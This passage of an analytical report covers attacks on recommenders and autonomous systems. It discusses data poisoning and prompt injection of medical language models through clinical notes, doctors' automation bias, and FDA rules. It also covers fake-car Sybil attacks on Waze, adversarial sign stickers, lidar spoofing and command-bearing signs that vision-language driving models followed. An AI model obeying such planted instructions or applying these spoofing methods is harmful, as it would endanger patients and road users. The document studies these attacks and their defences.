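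*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026) says that having experts read all the training data in advance is impractical and far too expensive. It also warns that hospitals could mistake the effects of poisoning for an attack on the running system and look for the cause in the wrong place.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between terms, such as a drug and a disease it treats. A program extracts the claims from an answer and looks for matching links in the graph. The check caught 91.9 percent of harmful answers, and roughly a fifth of its alarms were false. The share of false alarms would probably be larger in real use, as with the filters for doctored product descriptions.

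The graph can expose a drug that doesn't treat the disease, but it would have been less useful against Practice Fusion's menu, because opioids do relieve pain. To catch that kind of manipulation, the graph would also need to record which patients should get a treatment and which treatments doctors should try first.

### Instructions in a patient's file

An attacker can also interfere after a model's main training. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) covers malicious prompts and the poisoning of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job. The researchers tried to make models discourage COVID-19 vaccination, suggest dangerous drug combinations and recommend unnecessary scans. They tested GPT-4 and open models, including one specially trained on medical text. A commercial attacker would probably be most interested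 in the scans, because somebody earns money from each one and the patient may never find out it was unnecessary.

Prompt injection doesn't require access to the model's training. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) argues that for systems that retrieve documents or act as agents, planted instructions are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. They could be on a web page or in a clinical note. Notes are a particular problem because a patient's file contains text from many people, including referring doctors, other hospitals and sometimes the patient. The suggested precautions include isolating retrieved material and checking where it came from. Checking the source would help with an unknown website, but less with a planted sentence that a trusted colleague had unknowingly copied into a letter.

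False evidence may be a bigger problem than planted commands in clinical software, as it was in Chen and colleagues' tests of search assistants. An invented test result or a false entry in a patient's history could mislead a doctor as easily as a model.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

These attacks harm a patient only if a doctor acts on the advice. Researchers can test whether doctors reject bad advice by giving them recommendations that are deliberately wrong.

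In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and assign them categories on a standard scale. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls this study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

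| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures compare the radiologists' results with correct and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. Some of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped them.

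*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate its advice critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them and use conventional sources. Half of the doctors received the model's real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

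The doctors who received flawed advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the other doctors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 20. The advice contained errors in only half of the cases. If the other half were unaffected, the doctors lost about 28 points on the cases with wrong advice. That is a large loss for people who had just learned to look out for such mistakes, though they clearly didn't accept everything they read.

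If a manipulated program keeps recommending a treatment that doesn't work, doctors may not notice that patients aren't getting better. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors trusted an AI system that had wrongly sorted patients into two groups, although they had the information they needed to reject the classification. In the first experiment, the treatment worked moderately well, and equally well for both groups. In the second, it didn't work for either group, and the doctors didn't realise it was useless.

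Doctors may also keep making a manipulated recommender's errors after it is removed. In an experiment by Vicente and co-authors (2025), 86 medical students classified tissue samples for a fictitious disease, some with help from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. After the help stopped, these students still made more errors on that type than students who had never used the AI. Through the feedback loop, the recommender's next version could learn the same error from the affected doctors' decisions.

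### Doctors who keep their own judgement

Other experiments are more encouraging. In a study that Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care doctors, used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. The doctors' accuracy stayed steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more often than experienced doctors.

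However, doctors who saw the AI's suggestion before forming an opinion were more likely to go along with it, especially if it came with an explanation. Practice Fusion's alerts appeared during the visit, when doctors might not yet have decided on a treatment. A program that showed its advice only after the doctor had made a diagnosis would probably be safer, but it would also be slower and less convenient.

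*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a trial in real clinics that compared the notes of doctors whose patients had first talked to a chatbot with the notes of doctors who had no such help. A program that tried to tell the two sets apart did little better than guessing, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the doctors weren't just copying the chatbot. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly agreed with what doctors would have written anyway. The researchers didn't plant errors, so the trial can't show how many the doctors would have caught.

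Doctors can also be too sceptical. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, in which those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 percent on written cases and those without it 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so many of the doctors who had it evidently failed to benefit from its better answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement. There are some signs that training in how to use AI increases the benefit.

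Medical Economics cites a review of 52 studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone or the best doctors alone. It also reports that people often override advice they know is more accurate than their own judgment, and that highly trained experts do this most.

This affects how we should interpret the protective effect of experience. One doctor might accept 95 percent of correct advice and 60 percent of wrong advice, while another accepts 50 percent of correct advice and 15 percent of wrong advice. The second is much harder to manipulate but no better at telling good advice from bad, since the gap is 35 points for both. An experiment that tests only wrong AI advice would make the second doctor look like the better safeguard. But in ordinary use, when most of the advice is right, that doctor's patients would lose much of the benefit.

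A better safeguard would help doctors decide when to be suspicious of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested one in a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three. Some of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, its colour based on the average rating from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 14 points.

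The traffic light should work well when an attacker has corrupted a single model, because the other models' output would probably differ. It may work less well against a false entry in the patient's record, since all the models would receive the same entry. It would also help little against a vendor like Practice Fusion, which could leave the traffic light out of its software.

None of the experiments closely resembles an attack. Between 30 and 50 percent of the advice was wrong in the mammography study and the two ChatGPT trials, which should make errors easier to notice. A real attacker could give good advice for months and corrupt only the cases that mattered. But doctors in real clinics can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and their mistakes have consequences. They could catch manipulated advice more or less often than participants did in these studies.

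### The FDA's test for decision software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that helps professionals make decisions if it meets four criteria. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one from earlier that month.

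| Criterion | What the exemption requires | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software does not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors | A program that measures a nodule on a scan |
| 2 | It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines | A program that uses genetic data with no established relevance |
| 3 | It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing it | A program that advises patients |
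| 4 | It enables the professional to review the basis of the advice independently, and so not rely primarily on it | A program that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |

The MIT team's hypothetical diagnostic system could pass if it explained its suggestions well enough. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation for industry, recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing their sources in plain language and putting the most relevant information first, so that doctors aren't overwhelmed.

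The 24-hour prediction fails because the FDA thinks that automation bias increases when a doctor has to act urgently and has no time to consider other information. The agency used to address urgency under the third criterion and now addresses it under the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the overall approach hasn't changed and that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as urgent.

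The FDA has also relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. Such software fails the third criterion, but the FDA won't enforce the rules for devices if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic. This spares doctors a list of bad alternatives, but it could also make manipulation harder to spot, because a doctor who sees only one drug isn't reminded of the others.

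### Can doctors review the basis?

The experiments support parts of this test. Xu and colleagues found that laypeople were far more easily misled than doctors, which is a good reason to treat software for patients more strictly. The experienced doctors in the study also seem to have compared the AI's explanation with what they already knew, as the fourth criterion expects.

But the fourth criterion assumes that doctors who can review the basis of a recommendation won't rely mainly on the recommendation itself, and the evidence for that is weaker. The doctors in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case on average, other sources to consult and training in how to question AI, yet wrong advice still lowered their scores considerably. Urgency may worsen automation bias, but the bias clearly occurs without it. The doctors whom Vinas and colleagues tested had contrary evidence available and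 didn't use it. Explanations can even increase deference when the doctor sees them first. The mammography study is less relevant here because software that analyses images fails the first criterion, so the FDA already regulates it.

Language models create another difficulty because they can write a plausible explanation for almost any recommendation. A poisoned model's false reasons could be as fluent as a sound model's true ones. According to Covington, the new guidance does not address AI.

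The criterion's wording also concerns what the software is meant to do, so a developer can design a screen that lets doctors check the sources without measuring whether they catch mistakes. The FDA could ask for a small trial with deliberate errors in the advice before accepting that doctors can review it independently. The two trials with ChatGPT involved only 44 and 72 doctors, so this wouldn't be an enormous burden, at least for software that many hospitals will use. The trial should also measure how often doctors reject correct advice, because otherwise developers could pass it by making doctors distrust everything.

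Practice Fusion's alerts would be a hard case even for a stricter test. They didn't analyse images or signals, they used ordinary medical information, and they gave doctors a list of options, so they would probably have met the first three criteria. For the fourth, Practice Fusion could have cited the *New England Journal of Medicine* article from which the two companies took most of the treatments on the menu. A doctor who checked the source would have found a respected journal. The doctor would have had to read the article closely to learn that it described the benefits of opioids as much more questionable for chronic pain than for acute pain, and that the companies had added opioids to the list themselves.

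The doctor would probably have learned more from knowing who had paid for the alerts than from the article. The guidance doesn't address who pays. The transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) shows that the guidance omits the labelling requirements for decision software distributed for a drug company.

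## Navigation apps and driverless cars under attack

In the summer of 2013 Nimrod Partush, a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, thought of a way to avoid the traffic into Tel Aviv. If the navigation app Waze reported a false jam on the Coastal Highway, it would send other drivers to Route 4 and leave the highway clear for him. He and Professor Eran Yahav laughed about the idea and dropped it, according to NoCamels (2014). That winter they offered it as a project to two students, Shir Yadid and Meital Ben Sinai, who made it work.

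A navigation app is a recommender that suggests routes, but a driverless car, like the one in the MIT team's example, carries out its own decisions. An attacker can mislead both with false information about the road, though the methods and the likely damage differ a lot.

### Fifteen drivers who did not exist

A phone running Waze regularly sends its position to the company. Waze calculates the phone's speed from successive positions and combines the speeds of all the phones on a stretch of road to estimate how long that stretch takes to drive. It then recommends the route with the shortest total time. However, software can make a phone send a false position.

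The Technion team ran the ordinary Waze app on simulated phones and fed them invented positions. Creating accounts was easy because Waze asked for an email address but didn't verify it. *Exploiting Social Navigation*, by Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, describes how the team's first attempts to create a traffic jam failed. They parked groups of fake cars on a campus road, but Waze showed no jam, probably because it treated them as people who had opened the app but not yet set off. They then moved the cars at 15, 8 and finally 2 km/h, and still no jam appeared. The team concluded that Waze compared current speeds with earlier ones, which were always low on the campus.

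The fake cars drove the road at 70 km/h for 20 minutes before slowing down. Fifteen of them were then enough to turn the road red on Waze's map, with a reported speed of 8 km/h. The jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after they stopped. For one trip across the campus, Waze switched its recommendation from a 1.5 km route that took three minutes to a 1.6 km route that took four.

The researchers had given the fake cars random starting times and varied movements to make them look human-driven. When they removed these disguises, the jam still appeared.

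Press reports were more dramatic than the team's own paper. Ghermezian's *Israeli Students Hack GPS App Waze to Create Fake Traffic Jam* described thousands of fake users, and Hayadan's *Female students at the Technion carried out a cyber attack on "Waze"* described a jam that lasted for hours and made drivers leave their routes. The team's paper reports 15 fake cars and doesn't count any drivers who changed course. Hayadan adds that the supervisors told Waze about the attack, and that a vice president replied that the company was looking for ways to prevent others like it.

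### Outvoting real drivers

The campus experiment did not show how many fake cars an attacker would need on a road with real traffic. To investigate this, Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, 2015) sent groups of fast and slow fake cars down empty roads and read the speeds that Waze displayed. They worked mostly between three and five in the morning and stopped a test if a real Waze user came near, which happened twice.

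On an empty road, one slow car was enough for Waze to show a jam. The car's speed had to fall below 40 mph on a highway with a 65 mph limit, 20 mph on a local road with a 45 mph limit, or 15 mph on a residential street with a 25 mph limit. These fixed thresholds don't fit the Technion result very well, since the first fake cars on the campus were slower than any of them. Waze may have changed its method between the two studies or treated the campus as a special case.

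When fast and slow cars shared a road, Waze gave extra weight to whichever group was larger. The researchers inferred this formula:

displayed speed = (n × V + m × A) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of cars in the larger group and V is their speed, m is the number in the smaller group, and A is the ordinary average speed of all the cars. Suppose ten real drivers are doing 65 mph on a highway, and an attacker adds fake cars doing 10 mph:

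| Fake cars | Ordinary average | Waze's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46.7 mph | 58.9 mph |
| 9 | 38.9 mph | 52.7 mph |
| 11 | 36.2 mph | 22.5 mph |
| 20 | 28.3 mph | 16.1 mph |

With an ordinary average, nine fakes would have produced a jam. Waze's formula discounts whichever group is in the minority, so it stops protecting real drivers once the fakes outnumber them. The top half of the table is less certain because Waze displayed speeds only for roads it considered congested, so the researchers couldn't check the formula where normal traffic was in the majority.

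Wang, Wang and colleagues found that Waze diverted drivers from a road marked red only if it estimated that the detour would be quicker than staying on that road. At 65 mph, a five-mile stretch takes 4.6 minutes. If Waze estimates that traffic is moving at 22.5 mph, the stretch would take 13.3 minutes, so it will recommend any detour that adds less than about 8.7 minutes to the normal journey.

Diverted drivers also stop sending speeds from the supposedly jammed road, so fewer real reports remain to correct the error. In the researchers' tests, a fake jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if no other cars came by, but cleared two to five minutes after speeds returned to normal. Three slow fake cars returning every ten minutes kept a jam going for an entire 50-minute test, even though two fast cars kept passing through.

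Drivers offer little protection against these attacks because they use the app precisely when they can't check it, to learn about roads several miles ahead. A doctor, by contrast, can examine the patient before accepting a diagnosis.

### A thousand ghost riders in Texas

A laptop could run only about ten simulated phones at once, so the Santa Barbara researchers studied how the Waze app communicated with its servers and wrote small programs that sent the same messages. A single server ran 1,000 of these "ghost riders" using 2 percent of its processing power. The researchers sent them down a secluded highway in rural Texas at 15 mph in the middle of the night, looping them back every 15 minutes for an hour. Waze showed a traffic jam after five minutes and kept showing it until the test ended.

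Google, which owns both Waze and Google Maps, copied fake accidents from Waze to Google Maps after about two minutes without verifying them, but it didn't copy fake jams. Such reports may influence drivers who see them on the map, but Ben Sinai and colleagues found that reporting an obstacle by hand didn't affect Waze's choice of route. Neither did pressing the app's "traffic jam" button, so someone who wanted to divert traffic had to fake the movement of cars.

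Attackers could also use ghost riders to follow people. Waze showed its users the positions of nearby drivers, and a program could request the same data for any area, even one in another country. The researchers tracked a virtual car of their own through central Los Angeles and captured 16 of the 18 positions it sent. After they told Google, a Waze update in April 2016 stopped the app from reporting positions when people weren't driving and hid the start and end of each trip. Waze's documentation says the changes save energy. The changes make tracking harder, but a fake car can still report that it is driving slowly.

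### Proving that two phones have met

Wang, Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that relies on a ghost rider being unable to physically meet anyone. When two phones appear to be close, Waze would tell one of them to broadcast a Wi-Fi network with a random name. If the other phone sends the right name back, it must have been near enough to pick up the signal, and Waze would record a link between them. In tests with two real cars averaging 65 mph, this worked 98 percent of the time when the cars were within 80 metres of each other.

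The links gradually form a network. Trust starts at a few known places, such as cafés with public Wi-Fi, and spreads along the links. Ghost riders can claim to have met one another, but they connect to the rest of the network only through real phones that the attacker carries around, so little trust reaches them.

The researchers simulated a network with 10,000 real users and 1,000 ghost riders. When the attacker had one real phone, the method almost always ranked ghost riders as more suspicious than real users (an AUC above 0.98), even after 50,000 recorded encounters with real users. An attacker would have needed at least 500 real phones to reduce the method to guesswork. Needing that many phones makes fake identities expensive, as Resnick and Sami's theorem requires, but the simulation used a general model of how people meet, not records of real drivers.

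Small attacks are harder to catch. With 20 ghost riders, the AUC was 0.90, meaning an average fake looked less suspicious than about 1,000 of the 10,000 real users. Twenty ghost riders could outnumber the real drivers on many quiet roads. The defence would also require Waze to record which users had been near one another, and some people would consider that loss of privacy worse than a false traffic jam.

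Ben Sinai and colleagues preferred to check a phone's claimed position against the mobile mast it was using. This needs no network of encounters, but it needs the phone companies' cooperation, and perhaps payment. Wang, Wang and colleagues thought mast-based checks were impractical on a large scale.

### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

Neither check would necessarily have stopped Simon Weckert, a Berlin artist who used real phones at their true locations. In early 2020 he released a video of himself pulling a handcart with 99 second-hand smartphones along several main streets, including one outside Google's office. Google Maps displayed a heavy traffic jam where the phones were, according to The New Daily's *Berlin artist uses handcart full of smartphones to trick Google Maps* (2020).

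According to NDTV, Google Maps estimates traffic from the number of phones on a street and how fast they are moving. Weckert said each of his phones had its own SIM card and was using Maps for navigation. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) reports that he also found the jam didn't appear if the cart stopped. The Technion students' parked cars had also failed to create a jam on Waze. NDTV at first warned that Weckert's video could be a fake, but he confirmed in a later interview, *One year, 99 phones* (2020), that the stunt was real.

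The Japan Media Arts Festival, which gave the work an award, writes that it affected the physical world by sending cars along other routes. Google Maps is supposed to route drivers around a jam, but nobody seems to have counted how many cars changed route. The main evidence is still Weckert's own video and his account of it.

All these demonstrations are at least six years old, and the number of fake cars that worked then may not work now. Weckert's cart suggests that better checks on accounts can't solve the whole problem. All 99 phones reported their true locations and were moving at walking pace, but Google mistakenly treated them as 99 cars.

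### How a driverless car handles a stop sign

When a driverless car approaches a junction, it first senses its surroundings. Cameras record the scene, radar measures distances and speeds with radio waves, and lidar measures distances with laser pulses. Software then classifies what the sensors detect, for example as a stop sign, a cyclist or a row of cones. A planning program predicts what other road users will do and chooses a path and a speed. The car then steers, accelerates or brakes. It repeats these steps many times a second.

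An altered sign enters through the camera and causes a mistake in classification. It is input manipulation, like a seller's doctored product description, but the attacker has to put it beside the road. False signals target the sensors more directly. Lidar, for example, calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

A lidar pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has bounced off an object 30 metres away. If an attacker fires a matching pulse that arrives after 100 billionths of a second, the lidar may register an object 15 metres away that isn't there. The attacker must aim at the sensor and get the timing right, which is difficult when the car is moving.

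Someone who breaks into the car's computers remotely could interfere with any stage, not just the sensors, or send commands straight to the brakes.

### Stickers that worked in the laboratory

Researchers have attacked models that read traffic signs since at least 2017. One well-known method from 2018, RP₂, calculates a pattern of stickers that makes a model misread or miss a stop sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs that people would struggle to tell from normal ones. Most of the other tests used models that researchers had built or downloaded.

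Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four popular car models sold in the United States. They presented the work, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. Like the calculated attacks on film recommenders, these attacks rely on a stand-in, because carmakers keep their own sign-recognition models secret. The researchers designed stickers using two stand-in models, put them on stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park, and drove towards the signs. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, stand-in, car and sign, and the researchers tried each one three times.

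| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations tested on cars | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 10 | 1 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10 | 1 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 10 | 0 |

The two successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in all three attempts, while the other 28 never worked. FTE failed on all four cars, although it had transferred best between laboratory models and its inventors had also fooled a commercial car with it. The researchers had to rebuild the attacks from the published descriptions, so a mistake in their version could explain some failures. However, the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, in laboratory tests.

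### A car that remembers the sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues think memory may be a major reason for the failures. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. These cars seem to store a sign's type and position until they have passed it.

This makes it harder to hide a sign, because a single correct reading is enough for the car to remember it. It also makes it easier to fake one. A simplified calculation shows how large the difference can be. If the car gets n separate chances to read the sign, and the attack works with probability p each time, then:

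chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten chances, an attack that hides the sign 90 percent of the time succeeds overall 35 percent of the time, while one that fakes a sign 10 percent of the time succeeds 65 percent of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because the sign looks much the same from one moment to the next, so the actual gap would be smaller. When the researchers re-examined earlier attacks and took memory into account, some with published success rates of 50 to 90 percent fell to 6.6 percent or less.

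But memory can't fully explain the results in the car park, because the one car without it resisted every stop-sign attack, and the car that missed the stop sign had it. The carmakers' models probably differ from the stand-in models in other ways that matter more, as the platforms' models did in Xie and colleagues' work on fake film viewers.

These tests are also limited evidence about driverless cars. People drive all four models, and an attack counted as successful if the dashboard didn't display the sign when it should have. The sign reader's output was therefore mostly advice too, and a driver who saw the stop sign could still brake. The car park's 5 mph speed limit gave the cars a long time to read each sign. At normal speeds they would have fewer chances, which might help someone trying to hide a sign from them.

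### Signs that contain instructions

Some newer experimental driving systems use models that interpret both images and language. These models can follow a sign that says "Road closed, use left lane" even if they weren't trained on that exact sign. They may also follow text written by an attacker, which is a form of prompt injection. In a 2025 experiment called CHAI, researchers placed signs with short commands in scenes shown to such models, and the models often followed the commands.

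The search assistants in Chen and colleagues' tests almost always ignored hidden commands, so driving models may also learn to resist the crudest signs. But a car has to obey some of the instructions it finds on the road, so it can't treat them all as suspect the way a shopping assistant can with instructions on a web page. It would need to judge whether a sign was official, and a careful forgery could fool people too.

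### Several sensors and a safe stop

A car can detect some attacks by comparing data from its sensors. A sticker may change what the camera reads, but it won't move the sign or alter the shape that the lidar measures. Comparing sensors protects better against imaginary obstacles than against altered signs, because lidar and radar can't read the number on a speed limit sign. For signs, it is better to compare the camera's reading with a stored map. If the map has a stop sign at a junction and the camera doesn't detect one, the car can slow down until the mismatch is resolved.

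The designer must also decide what the car does when its sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either the camera or the lidar detects an obstacle, an attacker must deceive both sensors to hide an obstacle, but only one to make the car stop. If it brakes only when both detect an obstacle, deceiving one sensor is enough to hide it, but the attacker must deceive both to make the car stop. The first rule is usually safer in a city, although it makes needless stops easier to cause.

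Plausibility checks rely on real objects obeying physics. A lorry doesn't appear 15 metres ahead without having approached from somewhere, and a parked car doesn't vanish for a tenth of a second. An attacker can pass such a check by making a false object approach gradually, but to do this they must control the signal more precisely and for longer.

When the car can't resolve a conflict, it can slow down or stop. The distance it needs for this grows with the square of its speed:

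braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

With firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 60 metres from 65 mph. Slowing down early therefore leaves much more room for mistakes. But a stationary car in a fast lane is a hazard, and people can exploit cautious driving. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, without needing to calculate a sticker pattern.

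Navigation companies can also check whether the data they receive is plausible. Ninety-nine phones within a metre of one another can't be in 99 cars, and a thousand cars sending data from one internet address are suspicious. But Google can't ignore every cluster of phones, because passengers on a crowded bus also carry many phones close together. A patient attacker can also avoid these checks by spreading the phones out or using several addresses.

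### Breaking in from a distance

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system's internet connection while a journalist was driving it on a highway. They cut the power to the wheels from miles away. The Jeep was an ordinary car, but the journalist could do very little once the accelerator stopped working. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

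UN Regulation 155, a vehicle cybersecurity rule adopted in 2020, is aimed at this kind of threat. The European Union has required it for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. To get a model approved, a manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cyber risks throughout the vehicle's life. The manufacturer must assess the risks to each vehicle type, test its protections, watch for attacks on vehicles already on the road, and report to the authorities at least once a year. A companion rule, Regulation 156, covers software updates.

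Regulation 155's list of threats includes a Sybil attack, in which false messages make a vehicle register many other vehicles that aren't there. The list mostly covers messages, software and electronic parts. A sticker on a public sign changes none of these, but a manufacturer can still include stickers in its risk assessment. The regulation applies to vehicles and not to apps on drivers' phones, so it covers a Sybil attack on a vehicle but not one on a navigation app. The United States doesn't apply the regulation.

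### Waymo's closed lanes

In 2026, driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, made mistakes even though nobody attacked them. These mistakes show how a dangerous fault in such a car is discovered and how well a company can repair it.

In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks on freeways. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both.

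Waymo began sending out new software on 16 June, and every car had it by 29 June without any owner having to visit a garage. The update helped the cars recognise roadworks and made them slow down when they might be in them. Waymo also let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a closed lane. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The repair did not fix the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The three cars on 9 November drove into roadworks near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic, and briefly drove on the hard shoulder. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling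 them an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem.

California's order applied only within the state, but Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas where Waymo had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such halt in California that year.

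On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, and Rivers writes that they appear to cover all 4,488 cars in its fleet. The recall over closed freeway lanes had no final remedy by the end of the month, so the cars stayed off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The other recall followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic and something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. Waymo had finished that repair on 6 November, before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

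The evidence from two other recalls is similarly mixed. In December 2025 Waymo recalled cars that had stopped for school buses but then set off while the buses' red lights were still flashing. All the affected cars already had new software, according to NHTSA's report on that recall. In November 2026 the regulator began asking whether the update had failed, because most of the known violations had happened after it, Claims Journal reports. A May 2026 recall covered cars that slowed but didn't stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. Those cars had received an interim remedy, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

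These faults were easy to notice because eleven cars in closed lanes left recordings and witnesses. A regulator could also order the company to stop. Waymo says its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which may well be true even though the same software makes the same unusual mistake in one car after another. By contrast, a driver whom Waze sends around an imaginary jam usually never learns that the road was clear. Misleading routes also have no equivalent of a recall, and nobody outside the company could easily tell how often they happen.

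### Misled from afar or deceived on the spot

The fake traffic in Texas needed only a server and an internet connection. If a false jam sent 1,000 drivers on a detour that took five minutes longer, they would lose about 83 hours in total, but no single driver would have much reason to complain. An attacker using a sticker or a laser to fool a driverless car usually has to go to the site of the attack and can affect only the cars that pass it. But a car that missed one stop sign could kill somebody before anyone had time to report the problem.

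There are exceptions on both sides. Weckert had to walk through Berlin to fool a navigation app, though Wang, Wang and colleagues might have tried to fool the same app remotely from California. A false traffic jam could cause immediate harm if it delayed an ambulance or, as Ben Sinai and colleagues warn, sent drivers down an unsuitable road. A driverless car that relied on crowdsourced traffic data for its route could be sent on the same needless detour as other drivers.

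An attacker who breaks into a car remotely doesn't need to be near it, and could reach far more cars through a fleet-wide update. Waymo took 13 days to install its roadworks fix in every car that could drive without a human. An attacker who inserted malicious code into such an update could reach thousands of cars, and might not have to wait for them to pass a particular sign.

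## How the threat to recommenders differs from the threat to machines that act

Outsiders can mislead both a shopping site and a driverless taxi with false data, but the means they need and the kinds of damage they cause differ. The table compares a typical recommender with a typical machine that acts by itself.

| | Recommenders | Machines that act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the system | Anyone with an account or a web page | Someone near the machine, or a skilled intruder |
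| What the attacker must supply | Many false reactions, or one effective text | A false object or signal in the right place, or malicious code |
| Is there a correct answer? | Often not, or only later | Usually |
| How harm arises | Through many people's choices, over minutes or months | Through the machine's next movement, within seconds |
| Who notices | Often nobody | Passengers, passers-by, the police |
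| After retraining | The effect can survive in genuine users' reactions | A false sign has no lasting effect unless the machine learns from it |
| Can someone undo it? | The ranking, but rarely people's choices | The software fault, but not an injury |
| What attackers gain | Sales, votes, attention | Mostly disruption or harm |

### Using the same entrance as everyone else

An attacker can often mislead a recommender by doing what any customer does, as Yang and colleagues did by opening pages on YouTube and eBay. A driverless car also takes in data from strangers, since anybody can put up a sign, but an attacker who can't get near the car has to break into its computer systems.

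An intruder usually exploits a mistake that programmers can correct, but fake clicks are harder to classify. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) separates weaknesses that would not exist without AI from flaws in the underlying software. Fake clicks fit neither category well, because they would also work on a list of most-viewed products that used no machine learning, and the software that counts them does what its programmers intended. Twitter made a similar argument when it disputed CVE-2023-29218, the register entry on coordinated blocking.

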